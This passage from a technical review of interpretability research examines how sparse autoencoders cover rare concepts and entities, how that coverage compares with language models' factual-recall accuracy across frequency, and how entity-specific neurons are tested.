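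Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this. They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature can be strong or weak, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. They consider this the more realistic case and the strongest argument against the problem. They also looked at Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Latents crowded onto a manifold should point in almost the same direction, but few of the latents in Gemma Scope did. Some of the SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a near-duplicate, but in the one they examined more closely, those duplicates were all dead.

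Their estimate of $\alpha$ looks unreliable. In a few Gemma Scope dictionaries, they found that the activation frequency of latents falls with rank as a power between $-0.57$ and $-0.74$, from which they infer an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the power as $-(1+\alpha)$, which makes $\alpha$ negative. A negative $\alpha$ is always smaller than $\beta$, so these measurements would count against large-scale absorption. The evidence is weak either way, because the frequencies of latents need not match those of the underlying features.

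The threshold frequency for Sonnet also doesn't establish whether manifolds absorb most of the dictionary's latents. In the allocation model, the threshold falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ when every latent covers a new feature and as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ when manifolds absorb most latents. The measured threshold falls roughly as $1/N$, which fits no absorption with $\alpha$ near zero and heavy absorption with $\beta$ near zero equally well.

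### Learning a rare feature

The allocation model describes the best possible dictionary, but training may not reach it, and rare features suffer most when it falls short. Suppose that a latent's decoder vector is $\mathbf{d}$ and that it should be $\mathbf{d}^*$. Training adjusts $\mathbf{d}$ in small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Only tokens on which the feature is present carry any information about the error, so if these make up a share $p$ of the text, the average gradient is

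$$p\,(\mathbf{d}-\mathbf{d}^*)$$

With learning rate $\eta$, the error for a feature present on a fraction $p$ of tokens shrinks over time $t$ in proportion to $e^{-\eta p t}$. A feature present on one token in 10 million therefore takes 10,000 times as long to learn as one present on one token in 1,000.

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to a whole dictionary. If there are 16,384 features and the frequency of the $i$th is proportional to $1/i$, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest. Most SAE developers use Adam, a training method that adjusts the size of each step to the recent size of the gradient. In an idealized calculation, the ratio with Adam is still at least 128, the square root of 16,384.

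A latent can also stop learning. With a ReLU, a latent outputs zero and gets no gradient when its input is negative, so it stays dead if its input is negative on every token. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without preventive measures. Scarce examples are an obvious explanation, but Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that overlap between features is a separate cause. They generated artificial data from 1,024 known directions and varied the overlap between them. With no built-in overlap, every design worked reasonably well. With heavy overlap, SAEs that keep only the strongest latents lost over 95% of their dictionary at typical sparsity settings. Chaudhry and colleagues' own design, which adds a penalty to stabilize training, still lost about 41%.

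A model may represent similar entities, such as two obscure Swiss villages, with almost identical directions. This could reduce coverage of those entities beyond the effect of their rarity. Chaudhry and colleagues did not test entities, so this is only a possibility.

Vafaii and colleagues designed a training method, BeFOND, partly to correct the slow learning of rare features. It essentially divides each latent's update by how often the latent is expected to be active, which cancels the factor $p$ in the gradient. They prove the cancellation is exact if the expected pattern of activity matches the actual one. BeFOND also drops the encoder and estimates the latents' activities over repeated steps in which overlapping latents suppress one another.

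The test used artificial data with 16,384 known features packed into 768 dimensions, and every dictionary had exactly 16,384 latents. The table shows each method's F1 score for detecting the rarest quarter of the features. The modified versions include changes meant to prevent dead latents and other training adjustments.

| Method | Standard version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Learned threshold for each latent (JumpReLU) | 0.19 | 0.73 |
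| Strongest latents across a batch (BatchTopK) | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Nested dictionaries (Matryoshka) | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 0.52 | not tested |
| Repeated inference trained with Adam (mean-field) | 0.73 | not tested |
| Latents chosen one at a time (matching pursuit) | 0.82 | not tested |
| BeFOND | 0.95 | not tested |

The choice of method greatly affects the chance of finding rare features. Dead latents probably explain much of the standard JumpReLU version's weakness. About half of its dictionary was dead, while the modified version had only 367 dead latents. But keeping latents alive is not enough for a high score. The SAE with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, the design closest to the one for Sonnet, scored only 0.52 even though fewer than 1% of its latents were dead.

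BeFOND changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of its lead comes from correcting for rarity. In a separate comparison, it scored 0.28 on rare features after 1,000 updates, while two versions built on ordinary gradients scored lower even after 100,000. Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the correction either. The artificial data also suit SAEs unusually well, because every feature is a fixed direction and the dictionary has room for all of them. Sonnet's dictionaries, by contrast, were probably far too small to hold every feature.

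BeFOND also outperformed the other methods on activations from Gemma 2 2B. With 524,000 latents, the single best latent for each of 113 classification tasks gave an average accuracy of 78.9%, against 77.4% for the best standard SAE with the same training. This advantage may not extend to obscure entities, because the training used only 50 million tokens, in which a name that occurs once in 12 million tokens would appear about four times.

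### Whether rare features recur across training runs

SAE training starts from random values, so two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs from independent runs on Pythia-160M, a small open model. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize overall similarity, measured by the cosine between decoder vectors. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

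For the SAE design that keeps the $k$ strongest latents, the average similarity was about 0.80, but it depended heavily on frequency. Latents that fired between 0.1 and 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51. The average rose to 0.74, 0.84 and 0.89 in the next three groups, and reached 0.96 for latents that fired more than about 27,000 times per million. Only 127 latents fell in the rarest group, and their similarities varied widely.

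A low similarity usually means the two latents respond to different things. Song and colleagues had a language model write an explanation for each latent in a sample of pairs, and rated how close the two explanations were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Many latents in the rarest group therefore probably have no real counterpart in the other run.

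They attribute the instability to a shortage of latents for rare features. In an artificial test, they divided 800 features into ten equal clusters of different frequency and trained SAEs with only 80 latents. The number of latents that matched a cluster's features was roughly proportional to the cluster's frequency to the power 1.4, so a cluster twice as common got about 2.6 times as many. By this formula, the most common cluster would get about 38 latents for its 80 features and the rarest only one or two. When a cluster has so few latents, the random starting values may determine which of its features get one.

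Having too many latents can also make different runs produce different dictionaries. With 160 latents for 80 equally common features, the dictionaries matched the true features closely (0.95) but matched each other less well (0.77), because several latents could match the same feature well. A latent that doesn't recur in another run may therefore still correspond to a real feature.

These results leave the meaning of Sonnet's 50% point unclear. The same half of the concepts at that frequency might get a latent in every run, perhaps because the model represents them more strongly, or each concept might get a latent in half of the runs. Templeton and colleagues report only one dictionary of each size, so their results can't distinguish the two. The Pythia results suggest that chance plays some part, especially since the 50% point of Sonnet's largest dictionary, about 0.08 mentions per million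 tokens, is just below the rarest group that Song and colleagues measured. The comparison is loose because a latent can fire without the name appearing.

### From single-word concepts to entities

Of the four categories, cities are the most similar to the entities in PopQA. The other three contain kinds of things rather than individual things, so questions such as who directed a film don't apply to them. The threshold is similar in all four categories, which gives some reason to expect other entities to follow the same curve. However, the selected concepts avoid many of the difficulties that entities bring. Cities with one-word, unambiguous names are easy to count and test, but people and films often have names of several words and may share them with others.

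Counting names may also understate how often a feature for a person is useful to an SAE. Templeton and colleagues found latents for famous people, including Amelia Earhart and Rosalind Franklin, that also fire on descriptions of the person and on relevant historical context. A text about Earhart's last flight might name her once and then refer to "she" and "the pilot" for several pages. If a latent for Earhart fires throughout, it fires far more often than her name appears, and the SAE could learn it even if the frequency of her name is below the threshold.

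The curve also can't show whether a concept's frequency matters in Sonnet's training data or in the SAE's. A rare concept may have no latent because Sonnet learned little about it, or because the SAE saw too few examples of it. Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs on a text mixture very similar to Sonnet's, so a concept that is rare in one is generally rare in the other, and they say they cannot separate the two effects. The allocation model relies only on the second effect, so it would produce a threshold near $1/N$ even if Sonnet represented every city equally well. Sonnet has learned about some London boroughs that have no latent.

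Researchers could separate the effects by keeping the model fixed and changing the SAE's training text, as they do when they train SAEs on a narrow domain. If the SAE learned latents for obscure cities after training on more text about them, the model must already have represented those cities in some form. If the SAE still learned no such latents, even with a large dictionary and many examples, the limit would more likely be what the model had learned.

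## Putting the two curves on one scale

The accuracy curves and the feature-coverage curve come from different models, entities and measures of frequency, so plotting them together would show little about which entities models answer questions about correctly and which have features. A fair comparison needs one model, one set of entities, one frequency measure, and a definition of success that can be applied to each entity for both answers and features.

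### What has to match

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, give an idea of how far an accuracy curve can shift between models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how well each reference matched a real publication. For 16 of the models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha\log_{10}P + \beta\log_{10}S + \gamma)$$

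where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The formula explains 60% of the variance. In a straight-line approximation, quality rises by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in size among the Llama models, and by 0.08 for each tenfold increase in $S$ across model families. On these figures, making a model ten times larger helps as much as choosing a topic with about 600 times as many works ($10^{0.224/0.080} \approx 630$). The factor for PopQA could be quite different, since $S$ counts works on a topic rather than mentions of an entity. But an accuracy curve borrowed from a model of another size could easily be wrong by a large factor on the frequency axis.

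Smith and colleagues suggest that a concept's signal grows with its frequency, that interference from other concepts shrinks with model size, and that a model recalls the concept when the signal exceeds the interference. The feature curve, by contrast, moves towards rarer entities when researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model. Whether features or answers appear first as frequency rises therefore depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the model.

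The two curves also have different denominators, since PopQA accuracy is a share of questions and feature coverage is a share of concepts. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions right in a set with ten questions per entity. It might answer all ten correctly for 30% of the entities and none for the rest, or three correctly for every entity. By a strict standard of reliable answering, the model succeeds on 30% of entities in the first case and on none in the second. Telling these cases apart requires several questions per entity.

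A model can answer some questions correctly just by choosing the more popular entity. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, a model tends to pick the country it has seen more often. This is a fairly good guess because larger countries generally get more mentions (the correlation between log size and log mentions is 0.62). It gives the wrong answer here, since Brazil is larger but the training text mentions it 67.3 million times and France 211.5 million times. In the small models they trained, the bias weakened but never disappeared. Comparison questions could therefore raise accuracy for popular entities even when a model has learned nothing else about them, so a study of this kind should leave such questions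 out.

### Four measures of frequency

Researchers have used at least four measures of how well known an entity is. These measures have different errors, particularly for entities that have several names or share a name with something else.

| Measure | Aliases and shared names | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | Little trouble, as each entity has its own article | Measures readers' interest, not training text |
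| Wikidata statements | Little trouble, as each entity has its own entry | Measures how much editors have recorded |
| Name counts | Misses unlisted aliases and merges entities with the same name | The size of the error varies between entities |
| Entity-linked mentions | Assigns each mention to an entity, whatever the wording | Linking mistakes and heavy computation |

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) indirectly supports using page views. It compares them with the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to an entity's name. Across 22 models, the rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. However, a name made of ordinary words can have a high probability even if hardly anyone writes about the entity.

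Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared entities' page views with how often they appear in training text. They used two OLMo models, whose 7.4 trillion tokens of training text are public. They sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types, such as people and places, and used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States. They then counted how often each entity's name and remaining aliases appeared. For each type, they kept only the 200 entities with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest.

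The rank correlation between counts and page views averaged 0.76 over all the selected entities. Within the most frequent group it was 0.41, and within the rarest group only 0.10. The overall figure is less impressive than it looks, because the sample leaves out the middle. If page views placed every frequent entity above every rare one but ordered each group at random, the correlation would already be 0.75. With perfect separation and correlations of $r_1$ and $r_2$ within the two groups, it would be

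$$0.75 + \frac{r_1+r_2}{8}$$

For people, the values within the groups are 0.003 and 0.557, so the formula gives 0.82, the same value Mozafari and colleagues report. Page views clearly separate celebrities from obscure people, but they poorly predict which of two obscure people appears more often in the training text. This may be partly because counts in the rarest group span a narrow range, so small errors can change the ranking a lot.

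Name counts may also be part of the problem. Among the most frequent entities, the correlation is 0.70 for locations but only 0.16 for works of art. An obscure film whose title is a common phrase gets a very high count, so selecting the entities with the highest counts favors such films, unless the researchers also removed ambiguous titles. The counts do seem to contain real information, though. When the larger OLMo model compared rare entities in pairs, its ranking had a correlation of 0.31 with the counts, three times its correlation with page views.

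Wikidata offers a way to estimate an entity's popularity without counting text. *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge* (2024) uses it to define obscure entities, and Giordano and Razniewski used the number of statements in an entity's entry. An entry can have many statements because someone imported a detailed catalogue, even if the entity rarely appears in ordinary text. Statement counts are convenient for choosing a varied sample, but they can't be converted into mentions per million tokens.

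### Linking mentions to entities

Entity-linked counts are the closest measure of how much a model read about an entity. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 small models on English Wikipedia and released the text with labels for the entities in each passage. The labels come from Wikipedia's hyperlinks, an entity linker, and a program that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. In an article about the quarterback Josh Allen, "Buffalo" means the Buffalo Bills in one sentence and the city in another. The labels distinguish these two meanings, which a search for the word would count together.

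Gottesman and colleagues compared the labels with several kinds of text search on 1,000 test entities. The labels found more correct passages for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the search. At least 97% of the passages they retrieved were correct, even when they retrieved very many. That share fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search on the main name, and to 27% for a search that ignored case and included every alias. Adding aliases therefore made the search worse overall. If only 27% of matches are correct, a raw count is almost four times the number of correct matches. On a logarithmic frequency scale, that error moves an entity more than half the distance between one power of ten and the next.

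A language model judged these passages, and it agreed well with three human annotators on a sample. Gottesman and colleagues separately checked 112 labelled mentions and found three errors. Neither check shows how many mentions the labels missed, so the counts may be too low for some entities.

Gottesman and colleagues found that PopQA accuracy followed the number of passages containing both subject and answer more closely than it followed page views or the count for either entity alone. The same was true of three models trained on other text. But a feature corresponds to an entity rather than to any one fact about it, so the number of entity mentions is the natural common axis, with the co-occurrence count recorded separately for each question.

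An entity's total also combines names that a model may not link to the same entity. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues asked the same PopQA questions using an entity's usual name and an alternative (*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, 2026). Pythia-12B, an open model, answered exactly one of the two questions correctly in 23.7% of the pairs. It correctly called David Guetta a DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In another pair, it gave the right sport for Pepillo II but the wrong one for José García Castro, the same man's name on Wikipedia. Alternative names and abbreviations caused more trouble than small changes in spelling.

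Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy was associated with both the frequency of the particular name and the entity's total frequency across all its names, and that the total often added information beyond the name's frequency. A study should therefore record both frequencies and use the same name in the question and the feature search. Otherwise, it might find a feature for "David Guetta" and count a wrong answer about "Jack Back", his alias, against that feature.

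If a model's training text is private, counts from a public collection can still help to rank facts. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for each TriviaQA question in five collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between collections. But two collections can contain very different numbers of documents even when their rankings nearly match, so a public count cannot be used to locate a threshold in a private model.

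### Converting the thresholds

The threshold that Templeton and colleagues found for Sonnet's largest dictionary, about one mention per 12 million tokens, is a rate. In a corpus of $T$ tokens, a dictionary with $N$ alive latents has a threshold of roughly

$$n_{50} \approx \frac{T}{N} = \frac{2\times10^{12}}{1.2\times10^{7}} \approx 167{,}000 \text{ mentions}$$

for an assumed corpus of 2 trillion tokens (the size of Sonnet's is not public). For the smallest dictionary, the threshold would be about 2 million mentions. For scale, Chan and colleagues counted 6.8 million mentions of Luxembourg in the training text of OLMo 2, which has about 4 trillion tokens. That is about 20 times the threshold rate for the largest dictionary.

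Answer-accuracy results use counts of documents or passages, so they need converting too. BLOOM's 490 GB of English training text is about 120 billion tokens, at about four bytes per token. The LMEnt corpus has 3.6 billion tokens.

| Result | What the researchers counted | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of concepts have a feature (Sonnet, largest dictionary) | Appearances of the name | 1 per 12 million tokens |
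| 25% of TriviaQA answers correct (BLOOM, 176 billion parameters) | 10 documents with both question and answer entities | 1 per 12 billion tokens |
| Over 55% correct (same model) | 10,000 such documents | 1 per 12 million tokens |
| 66% of PopQA answers correct (LMEnt, 1 billion parameters) | More than 1,000 passages with both entities | More than 1 per 3.6 million tokens |

The match between the first and third rows is a coincidence. An entity appears in many documents that don't contain the answer to a particular question. If one in ten documents mentioning an entity also mentions the answer, an entity whose fact has 10,000 relevant documents appears in 100,000 documents, or at least once per 1.2 million tokens. That frequency is ten times the threshold for Sonnet's largest dictionary but slightly below the threshold for its smallest. The choice of dictionary alone would change whether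 the feature or the answer seems to come first.

A rate also doesn't show how many times an entity appeared in a model's training data. One mention per 12 million tokens is 167,000 mentions in 2 trillion tokens but only 300 in the LMEnt corpus. In the allocation account of SAE training, only the rate matters. A model learning facts presumably benefits from the extra mentions, even though they are spread through more text. No single conversion factor can therefore convert an accuracy threshold for BLOOM into one for Sonnet. The same caution applies to co-occurrence thresholds for linear relational embeddings, which are specific to particular models and describe relations rather than entities.

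### What two curves leave open

Even two curves from the same model and entities don't show how many entities fall into each of the four cases. Suppose that in one frequency range, or bin, the model gives reliable answers for 60% of the entities and researchers find features for 30%. The model could answer reliably for all of the entities with features, or for none of them.

| Overlap | Answer and feature | Answer only | Feature only | Neither |
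|---|---|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| As expected if unrelated | 18% | 42% | 12% | 28% |
| As large as possible | 30% | 30% | 0% | 40% |

To get the general limits, let $a$ be the share of entities with reliable answers, $f$ the share with features, and $o$ the share with both. The overlap can't be larger than either group, so $o \le \min(a,f)$. Entities with an answer, a feature or both make up $a+f-o$ of the bin, which can't exceed 1, so $o \ge a+f-1$. A share can't be negative either. Together,

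$$\max(0,\,a+f-1)\;\le\; o\;\le\;\min(a,f)$$

Subtracting $o$ from $a$ gives the share with an answer but no feature, and subtracting it from $f$ gives the share with a feature but no answer:

$$\max(0,\,a-f)\;\le\; a-o\;\le\;\min(a,\,1-f)$$

$$\max(0,\,f-a)\;\le\; f-o\;\le\;\min(f,\,1-a)$$

If the model answers correctly for 60% of entities ($a=0.6$) and features are recovered for 30% ($f=0.3$), then between 30% and 60% of entities have a correct answer but no recovered feature, and up to 30% have a recovered feature but no correct answer.

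The width of each interval is the smallest of $a$, $f$, $1-a$ and $1-f$, so the interval shrinks to a single value when either curve is at 0% or 100%. For example, Sonnet could list every London borough. If listing counts as answering, $a=1$, and the 40% of boroughs without features must all have answers. The intervals are widest, at 50 percentage points, when both curves are at 50%, so the uncertainty is greatest for entities of middling frequency, where both curves are climbing.

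### When popularity produces the correlation

Suppose a study records both results for each entity and finds that models answer more reliably about entities with features. Popularity alone could produce this pattern. In the invented example below, features and answers are unrelated within each group of 100 entities.

| Group | Answer and feature | Answer only | Feature only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
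| Famous | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Obscure | 2 | 18 | 8 | 72 |
| Combined | 74 | 36 | 16 | 74 |

Among famous entities, the model gives reliable answers for 90% of those with features (72 of 80) and 90% of those without (18 of 20). Among obscure entities, both figures are 20%. In the combined row, however, the figures are 82% with features (74 of 90) and 33% without (36 of 110). This 49-point difference arises entirely because famous entities are more likely to have both features and reliable answers, so it is not strong evidence that features matter for answers.

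Comparing entities within narrow frequency bins removes this effect if the frequencies are accurate. If they are not, a bin can contain both rare and common entities, and some of the false correlation returns. Page views would be a poor basis for bins in the tail, where their correlation with text counts is 0.10. Binning might also not remove other shared causes. For example, questions about places might be easier to answer than questions about films, and features for places might be easier to find, so the comparison should also be made within each type of entity.

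If a difference remains within bins, researchers would still need to switch features off to test whether those features contribute to the answers, as Templeton and colleagues did for Kobe Bryant.

### A proposed design

With an open-data model, researchers could measure all four cases directly. The numerical settings in the design proposed below are suggestions, not established standards.

1. **Choose a model and count mentions.** LMEnt would suit a pilot study because its labels already exist, but its models answer only about 7% of PopQA questions. OLMo 2 has larger and stronger models but no entity labels. Labelling LMEnt's 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight GPUs, so labelling 4 trillion would take about 15 years on the same hardware. A random 1% sample would take about eight weeks, and an entity with one mention per 12 million tokens would still appear about 3,300 times in it.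 Researchers would need to check the labels by hand, since most web text lacks Wikipedia's hyperlinks.

2. **Sample equally from each frequency range.** In LMEnt's corpus, about 13,000 entities have more than 1,000 hyperlinks pointing to them, while over 3 million have ten or fewer. A simple random sample of 1,000 linked entities would contain about three from the top group. Taking 300 from each tenfold range, with the same mix of people, places and works, would cover the whole curve.

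3. **Ask several questions about each entity.** Five facts in two wordings would be a reasonable minimum, and an entity could pass if the model gets at least four facts right in both wordings. If the chance of guessing each fact is 20% and the guesses are independent, fewer than 1% of unknown entities would pass even with a single wording. A rule that required only two correct facts out of five would let through 26%. Researchers should record the co-occurrence count for every fact and repeat some questions under an alternative name.

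4. **Include invented names.** Each invented entity gets a realistic name that never appears in the training text, along with the answers for a real entity of the same type and apparent nationality. The share of "correct" answers estimates how often the model can guess from the name. The feature search should cover the invented names too. If a latent passes for one of them, it probably responds to the spelling, and the pass rate shows how often the search makes this mistake.

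5. **Fix the feature criterion in advance.** For every entity, researchers could use 100 sentences that name it and 100 about similar entities, choose the latent that best separates them on half of the sentences, and test it on the other half. The second half is essential, because the best of a million latents will often separate a few sentences by luck. Using the same number of sentences for every entity prevents famous ones from getting a more thorough search. The search should cover several layers and dictionary sizes, with at least two training runs of each dictionary.

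6. **Count the four cases in each bin.** The main result would be a table of counts for each bin and dictionary, along with the difference in reliable answering between entities with and without features. Repeating the count with stricter and looser pass marks would show how much the four cases depend on the chosen thresholds.

Three hundred entities per range may be too few where features are scarce. If only 5% of the entities in a range have a feature, the sample contains about 15 of them, and the share of those 15 with reliable answers has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. Getting 100 entities with features in that range would take a sample of about 2,000.

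## Studies that measure internal structure and recall together

Two published studies come closest to this design. Yona and colleagues looked for a dedicated neuron for each of 200 popular entities and tested whether the model relies on it to recall facts. They studied each entity separately but left out rare ones. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared how often a fact's subject and answer appear together in training text with how well a linear map reproduces the model's recall. It covers a wide range of frequencies, but its main results are averages over whole relations.

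### Choosing a cell for each entity

Yona and colleagues chose 200 entities, starting with countries, cities and widely known people, then adding the most popular PopQA entities that had at least two questions. Nearly all of them probably belong to the top frequency group defined by Gottesman and colleagues, which contains only 0.3% of Wikipedia's entities. The results therefore can't show whether obscure entities have cells.

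To find a cell for Barack Obama, the researchers run the model on prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and record the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they express each activation as $z$, the number of standard deviations above that neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. They then give each neuron a stability score:

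$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The neuron with the highest score across all layers becomes the candidate cell. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers.

The score is higher for neurons that respond strongly and consistently, but a weak neuron can also score highly if it happens to respond almost equally to every prompt. With $z$ values of 9 and 11, a neuron scores $10^2/1 = 100$. With values of 1.99 and 2.01, it scores $2^2/0.01 = 400$, although its response is only a fifth as strong. Yona and colleagues report using two prompts per entity, and the model has about half a million neurons, so some close matches will occur by chance. Most of the candidates are probably not chance matches, however. When Yona and colleagues repeated the search on the version of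 the model trained to follow instructions, they found the same neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and a chance match between two numbers would be unlikely to persist through that much further training.

Some entities share a neuron. The search found the same one for Japan and the Empire of Japan, for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and for Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the search uses only the last token, so these neurons may partly detect that word. However, the search also found the same neuron for Paris written in several scripts, which a detector for one spelling would not explain.

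### Suppressing the cell

A neuron could respond to Obama without having any effect on the answers. To test this, Yona and colleagues multiply the cell's activation by a number $\alpha$, which they lower in steps from 1 to $-3$. At 1 nothing changes, at 0 the neuron is off, and at $-3$ it writes the opposite of its usual output at three times the strength. They measure how much recall remains from the log-probability of the correct answers, using names the model has never seen as a baseline. This suggests a formula like

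$$\text{retention} = \frac{\log p_\alpha - \log p_{\text{unknown}}}{\log p_1 - \log p_{\text{unknown}}}$$

where $p_\alpha$ is the probability of the correct answer with the cell scaled by $\alpha$, and $p_{\text{unknown}}$ is its probability when an unfamiliar name replaces the entity's. For Obama, retention fell from 1 to 0.123 at $\alpha=-3$. For Donald Trump, with the same neuron scaled in the same way, it stayed at 0.996.

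A cell passes if suppressing it causes a "substantial" loss for its own entity without disrupting the model in general. In Qwen2.5-7B, 131 of the 200 cells passed.

Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the cells are necessary for recall, which seems too strong. Multiplying a neuron's activation by $-3$ removes its normal contribution but also adds a disturbance, which could block an answer even if the model could recall it without the neuron. The comparison with Trump doesn't rule this out. If Obama's cell is barely active on Trump's name, the intervention changes almost nothing there, so the result mainly confirms that the cell is selective. A more informative control would reverse a different neuron that is equally active on Obama's name.

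### Injecting the cell

The injection test asks whether the cell can stand in for the name. In a question such as "Who is the spouse of X?", Yona and colleagues replace the model's vector at X with an average over many entities. They then set the Obama cell to a value based on its activation when Obama's name is present:

$$\text{injected value} = m + \alpha\,(v - m)$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's activation for Obama, $m$ is its average over entities, and $\alpha$ now controls how far the injection pushes the activation beyond that average. If the model then favours "Michelle", the neuron supplied enough information to identify Obama.

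There were 262 questions about the 131 entities with passing cells. The injection results cover only the 109 for which the model had a correct first token in its top five when the entity's name was present. The model succeeded on 69 of these (63.3%) with the right cell, and on two (1.8%) with only the average vector or with another entity's cell.

Yona and colleagues tried nine values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 200 and kept the best one for each entity, which they acknowledge may inflate the result. This selection can't account for most of the effect, because nine independent attempts, each with a 1.8% chance of success, would succeed at least once only about 15% of the time. At $\alpha=200$, the activation is 200 times as far from the average as it is when the model reads the name, so success at that value shows that the neuron can steer the model to the right facts but doesn't show that it normally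 does so by itself.

### Sorting the 200 entities into the four cases

The 109 correct answers came from 79 entities. Each entity had two questions, so both answers were correct for 30 entities and only one was correct for 49. Neither was correct for the other 52.

| | Both answers right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell passes (131 entities) | 30 | 49 | 52 |
| Cell fails (69 entities) | not reported | not reported | not reported |

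Most of the 153 questions that the model missed probably concern entities it can recall something about, even though they look like "feature only" cases. If every question had the same 41.6% chance of success regardless of the entity, the model would have missed both questions for about 45 entities, close to the actual 52. The misses may therefore depend as much on the particular questions as on the entities. They also include any question where the model gives the right answer a fairly high probability but ranks five other tokens above it.

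The suppression filter can pass an entity whose questions the model always gets wrong. Suppose that the correct answer has a probability of 1% when the name is present and ranks tenth. With an unfamiliar name its probability is 0.01%, and with the cell suppressed it is 0.02%. Retention is then

$$\frac{\log 0.0002 - \log 0.0001}{\log 0.01 - \log 0.0001} \approx 0.15$$

This is close to Obama's 0.123, although the model never had the answer in its top five. The filter measures the loss of whatever advantage the name gives, however small. If the model has learned nothing about an entity, the name gives no advantage, so the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is mostly noise. The clearest example of "feature only" would be an entity that the model recognizes but stores no facts about, and this filter would tend to reject it, though it might pass by accident.

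The injection results suggest that many of the missed entities have a working link between the cell and some weakly stored facts. An entity passes the injection test overall if the cell restores at least 30% of the probability that the name gives to the correct answer and beats both controls by a set margin. With a single cell, 74 of all 131 entities passed, including 41 of the 79 with a correct answer. If both counts use the same test, 33 of the 52 entities with no correct answer passed, a rate of 63%, compared with 52% for those with a correct answer. In those 33 cases, the cell seems to reproduce much of the name's effect, but the name itself doesn't raise the correct answer's probability enough to put it in the top five.

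Some cells may also represent something other than the intended entity. The list includes the films *Up* and *Cars* and the series *Friends*, and a prompt like "The origin of Cars" doesn't indicate that *Cars* is a film. A neuron that represents the ordinary word could respond to all the prompts containing the title. Suppressing that neuron might still reduce recall about the film, because the model has to process the title to recall facts about it.

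The 69 entities whose cells failed include China, Italy, Berlin, George Washington and *The Matrix*. Qwen2.5-7B can surely recall facts about all of these, so at least some of the failures belong under "answer only". Mali, Al Gore and *The Fog* passed, so whether a cell passes doesn't seem to depend on fame within this popular group.

The table doesn't give accuracy for the failing entities, so one can't tell whether the model answers better about entities with a passing cell. Measuring it would take only 138 more questions, and a difference of about ten percentage points would be large enough to notice. Even then, the comparison would be partly circular. A cell can pass only if the model recalls something about the entity that it could lose, so passing entities should have higher accuracy even if the cells play no special role. A fairer comparison would select cells without using the answers,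 for example by checking whether different names for an entity lead to the same neuron.

### Cells in other models

The instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B had 123 passing cells, nearly as many as the original. In four other model families, far fewer passed.

| Model | Cells that pass suppression (of 200) | Of these, entities that pass injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
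| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

The injection figures here allow up to five neurons per entity, which adds only one success for Qwen2.5-7B. In the four other families, different forms of a name led to the same neuron in only 30% to 50% of attempts. Suppressing a neuron in OLMo also reduced recall about the control entity, so the loss was less specific to the target entity.

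In Qwen3-8B, 42 entities had both a passing cell and a correct answer, while Llama-3.1-8B can have had at most 40. Yet Llama did much better than Qwen3-8B in the PopQA tests by Fan and colleagues. The difference in counts is therefore more likely to come from how the models store knowledge, with a search for single neurons suiting the Qwen models best, than from Llama knowing less about these entities. The filter may add to the gap, because its automatic checks include whether the cell is in an early layer, and candidates outside the Qwen family tend to be deeper. If the same check applied to every model, some of those candidates failed because of their position rather than their effect on recall.

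### Fitting a linear map to a relation

Merullo and colleagues studied linear relational embeddings (LREs), which map a subject's vector to an answer. The method of Hernandez and colleagues derives each map from the model's own computation rather than fitting it by regression to many pairs of subjects and answers.

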